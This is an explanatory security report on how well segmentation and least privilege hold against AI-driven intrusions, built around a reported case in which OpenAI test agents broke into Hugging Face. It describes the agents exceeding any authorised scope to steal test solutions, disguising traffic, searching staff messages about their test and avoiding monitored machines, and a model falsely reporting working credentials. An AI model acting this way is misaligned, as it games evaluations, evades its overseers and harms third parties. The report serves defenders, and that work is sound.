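Most attempts failed. Hugging Face said the route that worked was "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones". A failure rate calculated from the total number of actions would be misleading, according to Anzenna, a security company. The agents carried out 4,914 of those actions on other companies' systems before the intrusion into Hugging Face began, so Hugging Face's boundaries could not have stopped them.

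The agents got in through the service that processes uploaded datasets. Two flaws in how it handled those datasets let them read files from a worker, one of the isolated programs that do the processing, and then run their own code there. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from that first foothold to full control of the machines that ran the workers. Less than three hours later they had administrator access to other clusters, which are groups of machines that share work under one control system. OpenAI puts the time from one worker to several clusters at under 13 hours.

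That isn't especially fast, since the criminals in CrowdStrike's cases took 29 minutes on average to reach a second system. The agents' persistence seems to have mattered more than their speed. They returned to old leads, and whenever one of their short-lived environments disappeared, they rebuilt their tools in the next one.

### What they reached

The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to contain challenges and solutions from the test. They also read an internal operational database, without changing it, and some search records. OpenAI says they also downloaded four private code repositories, and Swarm traces found that they searched the company's Slack messages for information about their test. The agents did not get into the main production database. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and the software it publishes was unchanged.

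The agents' target was those five datasets, and OpenAI writes that they "successfully completed" their objectives. Intelliway counts the original objective as a failure because the agents accessed no other datasets. The damage was small largely because the objective was narrow. A ransomware group with administrator access to several clusters could have shut down much of the company. The limited harm is therefore poor evidence that the internal boundaries worked, and it is better to look at what happened at each one.

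### Credentials that opened too much

The agents needed software flaws to get in, but they spread mostly by using existing credentials and permissions, as the intruder at Pellow did. All three lateral movement techniques that noze describes relied on identities. The weaknesses were ordinary ones that a competent human tester would have recognised.

A worker could obtain the cloud credentials of the machine it ran on. A storage component also had much broader permission to start programs than it needed, and no rule blocked programs that requested control of the machine they ran on. The agents used these weaknesses to take over 11 machines. They then read a single stored object that contained 136 production keys.

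One of those keys admitted new devices to the company's private network, and the agents used it to register devices of their own 181 times. OpenAI says this got them around the network protections on the source code. Those protections would have refused anyone outside the private network, but anyone with the key could add a device to it.

Another credential belonged to an internal service that connected to several clusters. Hugging Face had given the service one identity with full administrator rights on all of them, instead of a separate, narrower identity for each. According to Anzenna, the agents had administrator access in two clusters within one second of using this credential. The clusters may have been well separated in every other respect, but anyone who held the shared credential could administer all of them.

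Short-lived credentials also gave less protection than usual, because the agents stole a signing key that the company's systems used to issue them. The agents could then issue themselves new credentials whenever the old ones expired.

Two of these routes shared an edge in the attack graph. Anzenna traces both the private-network key and the shared administrator credential to the object with 136 keys. Blocking the agents from reading that object would have closed both routes, unless copies of the credentials were stored elsewhere. The internal database would still have been exposed, because its password never changed and was stored in the worker's own settings. The agents used that password 24 minutes before they read the 136 keys.

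### Rules that refused the agents

Other boundaries held, most clearly the one around the main production database, which accepted connections only from approved network addresses. The agents tried twice to connect and failed both times, although they had joined the private network the evening before. Being inside that network was enough to get past the network protection for the source code (macrosegmentation), but the database had a narrower rule of its own (microsegmentation). Two attempts are limited evidence, though, and agents looking for test solutions may have had little reason to persist.

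Intelliway reports that the company's credential store, which had a harder test, denied 84 operations. If each had been an independent attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success, at least one would have succeeded about 99 per cent of the time. Many of the attempts were probably similar, so they amount to fewer than 84 separate tests. Still, this is the result one would expect if the attacker lacked the necessary permission, not if a control only made the attack tedious.

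Least privilege also limited what the agents could do with the cloud credentials they took from the machines. The credentials let them list parts of Hugging Face's cloud, but the provider refused every request to change something. According to Anzenna, all the agents' destructive requests were dry runs, which test whether a request would be allowed without carrying it out. They would have changed nothing even if allowed, but the refusals are still evidence of a boundary, because the provider checks permissions in dry runs too.

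One of OpenAI's examples shows that the limits on one identity can hold without protecting secrets that other identities can read. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a machine's temporary credentials. It could read information about that machine and the worker on it, but the cluster refused its requests for broader lists and stored secrets. Several of the company's other identities were poorly restricted, and some of the hundreds of agents at work found them and used them to read stored secrets.

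Something similar happened at the point of entry. The dataset service fetched only from a list of permitted web addresses, which blocked the agents' first attempts. They then made the service read its own local files, which the list did not cover.

The agents were refused, however often they asked, where the rules gave them no permission, but they eventually found any credential within reach that carried it. This description fits the evidence better than Anzenna's general explanation, which is that the controls that held made an action impossible and those that failed depended on judgement. Anzenna's explanation does not fully account for the password that never changed or the administrator credential shared by several clusters, because both were technical settings that had been set badly.

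### Disputed results

The two companies' accounts differ on whether the automatic build system ran the agents' code. The agents obtained write access to some source code and proposed a change, apparently so that the build system would run it and expose more credentials. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that execution controls blocked the attempt. OpenAI says the build system did run a small program that contacted an outside address. Both may be right if the controls let that program run but stopped a more harmful one, in which case the boundary held only partly.

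It is also unclear what protected Hugging Face's published software. The company checked the code that the agents could have changed and found no unauthorised changes that had reached customers. OpenAI says the agents' proposed change was closed and its branch deleted before anyone merged it. A required approval might have stopped a determined attempt to publish malicious code, but these agents may never have made such an attempt.

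The extent of the spread is also uncertain. OpenAI confirms that its agents had administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster, which they used only to list what was there. In another cluster, it confirms they had a program with control of its host machine. noze describes administrator access across several clusters. OpenAI confirms full control of at least one machine, while Hugging Face reports 11, but OpenAI also says its agents ran code on 41 workers. Each company worked from the logs it had, and the agents deliberately disguised much of their traffic.

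### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring uses language models to sort through security records, and these models linked several weak signals into a sign of compromise. Such links are hard to find. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation.

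But the system did not mark the alert as critical, so it did not page the on-call team. Hugging Face says it lost valuable time because of this mistake but does not say when the alert appeared. If it appeared on Saturday afternoon, a quick response might have confined the agents to the dataset workers. By Sunday morning, they had administrator access elsewhere. The agents spent about two and a half days inside the network before the company shut down the vulnerable service and cut off their access.

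OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance. On 27 June its monitoring raised an alert about agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to a security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. At both companies the software detected something, and the delay came in deciding how serious it was.

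Anzenna lists signs that defenders could have interpreted without a language model, including the 181 device registrations with one key and the use of a machine's credentials from addresses outside the company. Such alarms depend partly on hardening. Any unexpected use of a credential is suspicious if it has only one proper use, from one place, but if several services share the credential, someone has to work out which of them is behaving strangely.

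Cleaning up was also harder than usual. The agents had compressed and scrambled the data they took, and noze reports that a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the exposed secrets. Replacing only those would have left the other three-quarters valid. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked much of the analysis because they treated it as an attack. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model on its own machines, and says the work took hours instead of the usual days.

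On 19 July, agents running a different internal OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable store. They used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service without repeating the earlier agents' work.

After the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the flaws in the dataset service, stopped workers from obtaining their machines' cloud credentials, replaced the shared access with narrower permissions and tightened the rules on which programs its clusters will run. It rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced passwords, tokens and keys. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

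The evidence fits OpenAI's conclusion that least privilege and segmentation "remain as vital as ever", but that companies should assume no single control is fully robust. OpenAI's claim that the agents defeated "hardened production environments" is less convincing. Hugging Face had a permanent database password and an administrator credential that worked across clusters, so the intrusion shows how agents get through a partly hardened cloud. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, infers that the best models "will find an exploit if there is one to be found", but no published intrusion has yet tested a system without one.

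### Criminals and spies

The Hugging Face agents had no human attacker behind them, but people chose the targets in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anthropic, its model tried stolen credentials on one internal system after another and mapped which credentials worked on which systems. The model also sometimes incorrectly reported having working credentials, which slowed its operators.

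The group got into only a few of its roughly 30 targets. CYFIRMA's *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack*, a security company's assessment of a campaign of this kind, says that stronger identity controls and segmentation "remain effective". The low success rate doesn't necessarily support this, because most of the targets may have stopped the agents at the perimeter, leaving their internal boundaries untested.

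Amazon's threat-intelligence team provided more direct evidence in February 2026, when it reported that a Russian-speaking criminal, or a small group, had used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 firewalls around the world. The firewalls had management pages open to the internet and weak passwords without multi-factor authentication. The attackers then tried to move into the networks behind the firewalls. When they met better-defended systems, they generally moved on to easier ones.

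This helped the defended companies, but the benefit depended on what the attackers wanted. An attacker who will take money from any company has no reason to struggle with a difficult one, while a spy who needs documents from a particular ministry can't go elsewhere. The benefit may also shrink as attacks get cheaper, because an attacker who can run many agents at once doesn't have to choose between hard and easy targets.

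By autumn, attackers could run such campaigns with ready-made software. ARTEX is an open-source framework in which a person connects a language model of their choice and states a goal, and a team of agents carries out the attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, advises companies on defending against it and similar tools. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) lists ARTEX among attackers' key tools, along with CyberStrikeAI, the tool used in the AWS intrusion that Elastic reconstructed.

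The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers using ARTEX stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The developer withdrew the software in October, but copies still circulate. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet. The attackers' installations most often used cheap Chinese models without noticeable safeguards, so restrictions on the best American models would not have stopped most of these attacks.

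In one case, attackers compromised a cloud backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' environments. Customers cannot fully control the boundary between such a service and their own systems, and least privilege is difficult to apply there because the service must be able to read nearly everything it backs up. A customer could still deny the service permission to delete old backups or change live systems, but this would limit sabotage more than theft.

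*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises CrowdStrike's findings on a China-linked group that targeted more than 200 organisations with ARTEX in 11 days. A person directed the agents, which shared what they learned and tried other paths when blocked. In one intrusion, they used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone, 14 times the highest token limit AISI set for an attempt on The Last Ones. In a real attack, an agent might therefore be able to continue well past the point where AISI's limit would have stopped it.

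The agents also deliberately avoided machines with endpoint detection, software that monitors a machine for signs of an attack. For an attacker who won't risk being noticed, this software has some of the same effect as removing the routes through those machines. A company could check for this by deleting every monitored machine from its attack graph and seeing whether a path to the target remains. If one does, a cautious agent can probably find it; otherwise, the agent has to risk an alarm or give up.

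People were still in charge of the attacks in the ARTEX cases. As late as September, according to SiliconANGLE, Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, but it disclosed one on 16 November. Agents that chose every step themselves had already attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to.

### The attacks nobody reports

All these cases come from a sample biased toward successful attacks. If segmentation stops an intruder at the first machine, the company may record a minor infection, rebuild the machine and tell nobody. Companies also seldom pay to investigate failed attacks. The 72-hour cloud attack that Sygnia investigated is known because it succeeded.

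Published reports of intrusions cannot by themselves show whether segmentation works, because nobody publishes how many companies of each kind, well segmented or not, the intruders got into. Suppose that intruders get a first foothold in 500 well-segmented companies and 500 poorly segmented ones, and that only the companies where they spread further publish anything. If they spread in 10 per cent of the well-segmented companies and 60 per cent of the others, there will be 350 reports, 50 of them from well-segmented companies. Every report will describe boundaries that failed, even though good segmentation prevented five-sixths of the spread in the companies that had it. If segmentation were useless and intruders spread in 60 per cent of both groups, there would be 600 reports, and each would read much the same.

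Companies that suffer a serious intrusion rarely describe it in detail. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* calls each of Hugging Face's admissions "a sentence a legal team would rather not exist". Companies that publish such admissions may differ from the rest, perhaps by keeping better logs or having less to hide.

Commercial interests affect which lessons security vendors draw from intrusions. Delinea sells tools for managing credentials, and its analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion centres on credentials. Intelliway sells AI-run monitoring, and it concludes from the timeline of the same intrusion that companies need AI to analyse every alert. CrowdStrike sells endpoint detection and reports that attackers avoid machines that have it. Each of these conclusions may be correct, but none of the three companies would be likely to publish the opposite.

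The Hugging Face case avoids part of the problem. The same agents met strong and weak boundaries in one company within a few days, so comparing those boundaries does not depend on which companies choose to report. Investigators also recovered some of the agents' own logs, which recorded failed attempts as well as successful ones. An ordinary incident report relies on the victim's logs, where failures are easy to miss. However, the case covers only one company, and the agents did not test every boundary equally hard.

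Attackers' own records could help show where intrusions stopped. Amazon's account drew on notes in which the attackers recorded their failures, including services that were already patched and closed network ports. Some of the exposed ARTEX consoles presumably hold similar records for many more targets. If investigators can lawfully obtain those records, they could count how often agents got a foothold but went no further, and see what kind of boundary the agents stopped at.

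## Can defenders find and close the paths first?

Hugging Face could have found the stored object with 136 production keys before OpenAI's agents arrived. It owned the object and the machines that the agents took over, and it controlled who could read the object. Thorough search now takes little effort for owners as well as intruders, and the owner starts with far more information.

An intruder on Pellow's web server has to try requests to learn what the server's identity can do, and any refused request may set off an alarm. Pellow can read all its policies at once, search for paths from every machine and close the ones it finds, but the intruder needs only one path that Pellow has missed.

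In a Cisco-sponsored paper for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, Mogull (2026) thinks AI helps attackers more than defenders, because an attacker can put all their effort into one problem while a defender has to protect every system from every attacker. For example, Mogull says that when a software flaw is disclosed, the attacker needs one working exploit, but the defender must find every affected machine, test the patch and install it without breaking anything.

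The example fits software flaws better than permissions. Pellow can withdraw a permission with one request to its cloud provider, and the change applies to every machine that uses the identity. It is harder to know which permission to withdraw and what will stop working afterwards.

Many owners also know less about their systems than they could. In Permiso's *State of Identity Security Report 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 500 professionals, the share reporting comprehensive visibility of their identities fell from 93 per cent in 2024 to 46 per cent in 2025. Permiso, which sells identity security, attributes the fall to earlier overconfidence. That explanation seems more likely than nearly half of these organisations losing track of their identities within a year.

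### The repair cycle

To use its advantage, Pellow would first collect its policies and roles, a list of which identity each machine runs under, and logs of each identity's actions. From these it would draw the permission graph and search it for paths. It would rank the paths by what they reach, putting a path to the customer database above one to the tea pictures, and look for steps that several of the worst paths share.

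The deployment credential in the configuration folder is such a step. Before deleting it, Pellow has to check whether any program still reads it from there. Afterwards, Pellow has to confirm that the deployment tool can still install a new version of the shop. It then has to search for paths again when it adds a program or supplier, because each addition will create new edges in the graph.

The speed of this cycle greatly affects an intruder's chance of finding an open path. Suppose that ordinary changes at a company open two new paths to sensitive data every 30 days, at random times. If the company takes 30 days to find and close each one, two are open on average, and an intruder who arrives on a random day has a 14 per cent chance of finding none. If it takes three days, that chance rises to 82 per cent. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 38 per cent of organisations took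 more than three days to fix a policy problem in a live system.

### What automated reasoning can prove

An ordinary policy test checks one request at a time. Automated reasoning instead translates the policy into a logical formula and uses a program called a solver to look for any request that fits a description, such as "allowed, but not from the order service".

Suppose Pellow lets any identity whose name begins with "order" read the database's backups. Pellow tests every identity it has, and only the order service gets in. The solver would still find a problem, because someone could later create an identity called "order-test" and use it to read the backups. If the solver finds no request that would allow unintended access, that result covers every request the formula can describe, including those nobody thought to test.

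*Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues) describes how Amazon's cloud division (AWS) uses this kind of reasoning to reduce a complicated policy to a short set of statements about who has access. In June 2025, AWS extended its Access Analyzer tool to cover access from inside a customer's organisation (AWS, 2025). The tool checks the policies on identities and data together with the organisation-wide limits, lists every user and role that can reach a chosen data store, and repeats the check daily. According to AWS, security teams had previously done this by hand or with tools that look for known patterns.

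The customer has to choose which data stores IAM Access Analyzer monitors, so it won't analyze a forgotten copy of the database. It also doesn't report access by AWS's own services, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*. When it can't tell whether an outsider has access, it reports that they do, which produces some false alarms but fewer missed problems.

A correct list of who has access can also leave out people who could get it. Pellow's support worker, who can reset the finance manager's password, would not be on the list. Path-mapping tools such as BloodHound search for links of this kind, but only among the services and techniques their makers have modelled. Neither kind of tool will detect a password an engineer pasted into a chat message. A company that uses both can prove who has direct access to its most important data, but its search for indirect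 access may miss some paths.

When a company narrows a policy, automated reasoning can also prove that the new version allows nothing the old one denied. It can't rule out that the order service will later need a permission it hasn't used so far.

### Removing unused permissions

Companies have many unneeded permissions to remove. *Permissions on the Loose* examined 789 open-source serverless applications and found that 47.7 per cent had more permissions than their code needed. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. One cause is convenience, since 89 per cent of the applications gave all their functions the same permissions. In one task-management program, each of five functions had six permissions and used one, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them. Almost a fifth of the applications had an unneeded permission that could help an intruder gain higher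 privileges.

These are public projects, and companies may manage their live systems differently. Figures from live systems are even more striking, though they come from companies that sell access controls. SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* reports that Oso and Cyera studied 2.4 million workers and found that 96 per cent of permissions went unused over 90 days. Microsoft's older *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that identities used only 1 per cent of their permissions.

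A permission that nobody used for 90 days may still be necessary. Pellow might restore its database from a backup only once in three years, and it will need permission to do so then. A company can therefore delete fewer permissions than these figures suggest. But it can withdraw a rarely used permission and grant it again temporarily when someone needs it.

*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested how far software can prune permissions. The tool reads a role's policy and its log of past requests, then writes the narrowest policy that still allows those requests and looks much like the original. The resemblance makes it possible for a person to review the change. It also stops the tool from just listing every past request, because such a policy would block access to new files.

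Researchers tested a tool for removing excess permissions on 11 real roles in AWS accounts that colleagues had volunteered, with three months of logs for each. The tool took seconds per role and removed 76 per cent of the permitted actions on average. It cut one role from 726 actions to 20. *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with RESTRICTER* (2026) takes a similar approach, tightening each rule by comparing it with the access log.

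D'Antoni and colleagues tested whether the new policies would have broken anything by writing them from the early part of each log and checking them against the whole log. Policies written from the first half allowed every request for all 11 roles. When the policies were written from only the first tenth, one role's policy would have refused 38 per cent of its requests. Some programs create resources at the start of a project and delete or move them much later, so a short log misses part of their work.

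This is the best measured evidence for automatically reducing permissions, but nobody ran the live systems under the new policies. Three months of logs can also miss tasks that run only once a year. The method assumes that the logs contain no malicious requests, so if an intruder is already using a permission, the tool will treat that use as legitimate and keep the permission.

### Finding problems and fixing them

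The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's study helps compare the work of finding weaknesses with the work of fixing them. The Centre is a partnership between the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the government's science and technology department. Teams searched the government's public code in weekly sessions and built their own tools. The AI tokens cost about £32 for each of the 407 findings. The study gives no figure for staff time, which was probably the larger expense.

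One team passed each codebase through six AI agents in sequence, each of which challenged the previous one's conclusions. In one case this led an agent to downgrade a finding because a backup mechanism was in place. Another team ran ordinary scanners first and gave their output to the models as leads. The Centre concluded that how a team organised the work mattered more than which model it used, and that agents produced possible findings far faster than people could confirm them. AISI had the same experience in its own cloud, where the main human input was senior engineers' time.

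One critical weakness was in the automation behind an important digital service. An outsider could have made the automation run their code and might then have obtained its credentials, much as Pellow's intruder obtained the credential for the deployment tool. The organisations fixed the weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407 weaknesses.

As far as anyone can tell, the defenders found the flaws before attackers did, even though attackers could read the same code. That is encouraging, because the owner of a private cloud should have a larger head start. But the teams searched code, not the permissions of live systems. The study also doesn't report how long the repairs took or how many of the less serious findings remain open.

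### Why closing paths takes so long

Mogull says that changing a single firewall rule can take weeks or months in an organisation with a complex network. Microsegmentation, which requires mapping dependencies, can take years.

Few organisations that start microsegmentation seem to finish it. Omdia surveyed 352 security leaders in healthcare and manufacturing for *The State of Microsegmentation* (2026). Of the 334 who had begun, only 9 per cent said they had covered more than about four-fifths of their critical systems. The survey is distributed by a company that sells segmentation. Other industries may do better, because hospitals and factories have equipment that is unusually hard to segment.

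Some of that equipment is too old to patch regularly, if at all. Mogull advises disconnecting industrial control systems from any route to the internet. Where that is impossible, an organisation can use hardware that sends readings out but lets nothing in, or at least put two firewalls from different makers in front of the systems, so that an intruder needs a flaw in each.

Unclear ownership delays repairs even when the technical change is easy. A security team may see that an identity can read the customer database without knowing who relies on that access or who has the authority to remove it. If the engineer who set it up has left, leaving it in place carries the least career risk for everyone involved. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, organisations most often wanted the ability to analyse a policy change's impact before making it.

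Engineers add permissions in emergencies faster than reviews remove them. When the shop is down, an engineer at Pellow will grant whatever access gets it running again. *CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) describes a milder version of this habit, in which administrators grant overly broad access so that requests aren't refused, and plan to narrow it later. If emergency permissions expired after a day, nobody would have to remember to remove them, and an engineer who still needed the access could ask for it again.

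Owners can't fully control permissions that outside suppliers set. Many customers use ready-made policies that AWS writes and updates. According to *Permissions on the Loose*, AWS accidentally gave its support service permission to read customers' stored files in December 2021, when it had meant to show only information about the files. A customer who checks only its own changes would miss an edge that AWS added this way, which is one reason to repeat the whole search on a schedule.

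### Companies' own AI agents

Companies are now adding AI agents to their graphs as a new kind of identity. Suppose an analyst at Pellow builds an agent to answer questions about orders and lets it use the analyst's access to the customer database. A warehouse worker without database access can then ask the agent for a customer's address. The graph therefore needs an edge from everyone who can talk to the agent to everything the agent can reach.

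Kohler describes this problem in Microsoft's tools, where an employee with few privileges can use an agent that reaches sensitive resources with its maker's credentials. If the agent is open to the public, anonymous visitors may be able to use it to reach systems that normally require a login. An intruder who controls an agent template may also gain the identities of all the agents made from it. The settings involved can each be valid on their own, and different teams often own them.

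It is uncertain how common such routes are. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* reports that in 18 per cent of organisations, AWS's AI services can take on roles with seriously excessive permissions. Tenable sells tools for finding such roles, and an intruder cannot necessarily reach them through the AI services.

Pruning access based on past use probably works less well for agents than for ordinary programs. The order service makes much the same requests every day, while an agent's requests depend on what people ask it. It is safer to limit each of the agent's requests to what the person asking is allowed to see. The warehouse worker would then get no more data from the agent than from the database directly.

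Agents that help with hardening need particular care. An agent that can rewrite policies can also grant itself any permission. If an agent can read the company's attack graph, an intruder who takes it over can see the attack paths the company has already mapped. A company can reduce the first risk by letting the agent propose changes while a separate process, with its own checks, applies them.

### Policies written by AI

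Access policies are tedious to write, so they are an obvious job for AI. In *IAM Policy Autopilot*, Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) compared a language model with a conventional program that works out permissions from an application's source code. They replaced the policies of 12 components in a working chatbot, one at a time, to see what broke.

| Source of the policies | Components that worked every time | Permissions granted, compared with the program's |
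|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 11 of 12 | Same |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no guidance on naming resources | 1 of 12 | 0.7 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6, told to use wildcards when unsure | 11 of 12 | 1.4 times |
| The chatbot's developers | Already in use | 1.6 times |

Without wildcards, which are symbols that match any name, the model often left blanks that AWS rejected. Using wildcards made its policies nearly always work but doubled the access they granted. The model also named conditions that don't exist, and its training can't cover anything AWS introduced afterward. That is a real limitation, because AWS added 1,760 operations in 2025 alone. The researchers work for AWS and were testing their own program, but they also reported that it missed a permission because one component contacted AWS through a helper library.

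A solver can catch some of the model's mistakes. Hall and colleagues gave small open-weight models 282 faulty policies from a public forum, along with lists of requests that each policy should allow or refuse. A solver checked every attempted repair and showed the model which statements were at fault. With 10 requests per policy, the best model fully repaired 84 per cent of the policies, but with 50 requests it repaired only 2.5 per cent. Larger models would probably do much better, but the solver would still check only the listed requests. Some failed repairs dropped a restriction on network addresses, which the solver can detect only if one of the listed requests depends on that restriction.

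High success rates in this research may also reflect a standard that is easier to meet than good security. *Reparo* (2026) reports that 99 to 100 per cent of AI-written policies for 228 code repositories were valid after repair, meaning that a checking program accepted their form and terms. A policy could pass this check and still let everyone read everything.

### Enforcing changes in stages

Checks made before a change won't catch every problem, so companies usually introduce new rules gradually. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) describes a standard five-phase plan that starts with a very small, low-risk group and ends with the whole organisation. Microsoft's AI agent for this work can also create a rule in report-only mode, much like CISA's permissive mode, and leave it for an administrator to approve.

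Making changes in stages limits the harm from mistakes, but it can leave the worst attack paths open longest. Those paths usually run through powerful accounts, which a cautious plan reaches last, after the unimportant ones. When many serious paths share a step, it makes more sense to test the change thoroughly on a copy of the system and then apply it all at once, with someone ready to reverse it. Staging works better for the thousands of ordinary permissions.

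Bono and colleagues also ran a randomised trial of the agent with 162 freelance identity administrators. Those who had its suggestions scored 48 per cent higher across four tasks and needed 43 per cent less time for the same accuracy. On the hardest task, working out which standard protections were missing, the average score was 0.46 out of 1 with the agent and 0.15 without it. Microsoft was testing its own product in a simulated organisation, so the gains may be smaller in practice. The low scores without help still suggest that experienced administrators struggle to find missing protections, since four-fifths of the participants had more than three years' experience.

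### Do small organisations gain as much?

Microsoft simulated a small organisation, the kind that might benefit most. A company like Pellow has perhaps a few dozen identities, so it can search its whole graph in moments and has a realistic chance of closing every path. One person may know what every program is for, which would remove most of the trouble over ownership. If Pellow has always been in the cloud, it also has no old hardware. Mogull notes that cloud networks are easier to divide, although companies that copied an old data centre into the cloud often kept its open layout.

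But a small company may have nobody to do this work. Hall and colleagues warn that organisations without specialists tend to grant broad access to keep their services running. Tokens are unlikely to be too expensive, since the government study spent an average of about £1,400 on them per organisation. However, most shopkeepers couldn't judge the results. An owner who can't tell a real path from a false one may ignore the whole report, or withdraw a permission the shop needs to operate.

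Large organisations can afford the specialists, but their graphs keep growing while the specialists work, so they will probably find many more paths and still have some left. Small organisations could come closer to closing every path if someone else made most of the decisions for them. A cloud provider could do this by giving each new program only the permissions its code needs and making every exception expire unless the customer renews it. Pellow's old migration permission would then have expired two years ago without anyone remembering it.

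## Does hardening or faster detection change the odds more?

Suppose Pellow has closed every attack path it could find, and its only engineer has a free week. The engineer could look for paths the company missed, or write a program that automatically cuts off suspicious identities. The better choice depends largely on how fast an intruder can move compared with how fast Pellow can respond.

### A race between intruder and response

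A simple model of an attack as a race, using invented numbers, illustrates the choice between hardening and faster detection. An intruder needs k steps of t minutes each to reach the target. Each step has a chance d of raising an alarm when it ends. Pellow then needs R minutes to cut the intruder off and must finish by the end of the last step, so alarms near the end of the attack come too late. If m steps end early enough, Pellow's chance of stopping the attack is 1 − (1 − d)^m.

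Take an attack of four five-minute steps, a 20 per cent chance of an alarm at each step, and a ten-minute response. The attack lasts 20 minutes, so Pellow needs an alarm by minute 10. Only two steps have ended by then, which gives Pellow a 36 per cent chance of stopping the attack. If hardening has lengthened the path to eight steps, six of them end early enough and the chance rises to 74 per cent. An AI agent might need only ten seconds per step:

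| Time per step | Response time | Chance of stopping a four-step attack | Chance of stopping an eight-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 36% | 74% |
| 10 seconds | 10 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 36% | 74% |

At ten seconds per step, the longer attack takes 80 seconds, so a ten-minute response would be too late even if every step raised an alarm. The path would need 61 steps for an alarm on the first step to come early enough. A 20-second automatic response restores both original figures, because the odds depend on how many steps the intruder can take during the response.

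Longer attack paths therefore help only if the defender responds quickly enough. When that condition is met, lengthening the path and responding faster are interchangeable. In the four-step attack with five-minute steps, adding one step raises Pellow's chance of stopping the attack from 36 to 49 per cent, and so does responding five minutes faster.

Removing every path stops intruders at any speed and needs no response. But if Pellow closes a four-step path and overlooks an eight-step one, an intruder who searches exhaustively will find the longer path. If that intruder takes five minutes per step, closing the shorter path still raises the chance of stopping them from 36 to 74 per cent. Against the ten-second agent, it helps only if the response is automatic. Incomplete hardening can therefore help against an exhaustive attacker if the remaining paths are longer and the response comes in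 time.

An intruder succeeds only if a path is open and Pellow fails to stop them, so the two chances multiply. Suppose there is an even chance that Pellow has closed every path, and that it stops 36 per cent of intruders when a path remains. An intruder then succeeds 32 per cent of the time. Hardening that halved the chance of an open path would cut this to 16 per cent, and so would detection and response that halved the chance of failing to stop an intruder who finds one. The engineer should spend the week on whichever is easier to halve. If Pellow still responds by hand and expects ten-second attacks, that probably means automating the response, because better alarms and a few extra steps in the intruder's path would achieve nothing without it.

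### Assumptions that may fail

The race assumes that alarms are independent, but they often fail for the same reason. Suppose the logging that all the alarms depend on works in only half of attacks. When it works, each step has a 40 per cent chance of raising an alarm, so the average chance per step is still 20 per cent. Pellow now stops the slow eight-step attack only 48 per cent of the time, down from 74 per cent. The extra steps help less because none of them raises an alarm when the logging fails.

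An intruder who can tell which machines are unmonitored will also choose a path through them if one exists, so better alarms on other paths add nothing. Detection therefore has the same weakness against exhaustive search as hardening, since one unmonitored path can make the work on all the others useless.

A patient intruder gives Pellow more time but may be harder to notice. Suppose each of eight steps takes an hour and raises an alarm only 2 per cent of the time. A ten-minute response is fast enough for alarms from seven of the steps, but Pellow still stops only 13 per cent of such attacks. A 20-second response would stop no more. Against this intruder, the engineer should work on better alarms or removing the path.

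The race also assumes that every alarm leads to a response that removes the intruder. At Hugging Face, an alert paged nobody, which delayed the response, and an intruder with several identities can keep its access after losing one. Some harm can also occur before the last step, since an intruder may copy useful data on the way. The race leaves out one advantage for the defender, which is that an agent may fail several times before it completes a step, and each failure can raise an alarm too.

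### How each makes the other work better

Hardening makes alarms more informative by reducing the number of permitted routes. Suppose Pellow permits 200 kinds of connection between its programs, and each produces one odd but harmless event a month. If an intruder causes one more, an analyst has to find it among 201 events. If segmentation leaves only 20 kinds permitted, the analyst has 21 events to check and can finish much sooner. Any attempt to use one of the 180 blocked kinds is also suspicious in itself.

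Hardening can also slow an attack enough for people to respond. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends that defenders slow down suspicious connections and require a person's confirmation before anyone deletes or encrypts critical files. Password lockouts are a familiar example of such a delay.

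In the race, suppose Pellow delays every export of customer records by ten minutes. The ten-second agent completes three steps in half a minute, then has to wait before the fourth. An alarm at any of these three steps now leaves enough time for the ten-minute response, which raises Pellow's chance of stopping the attack from zero to 49 per cent. Without the alarms and response, the delay wouldn't stop the attack, because the agent could wait and then export the records.

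Containment limits the damage when an alarm is missed. Suppose Pellow holds 100,000 customer records in one database and stops 74 per cent of attacks. An attack then exposes about 26,000 records on average. If Pellow splits the records equally among four databases, and an intruder who gets through can reach only one, the average falls to about 6,500. Detection alone would match that only if Pellow stopped more than 93 per cent of attacks, which in the race would take about twice as many early alarms. The split wouldn't help if the four databases shared a credential, as the clusters at Hugging Face did.

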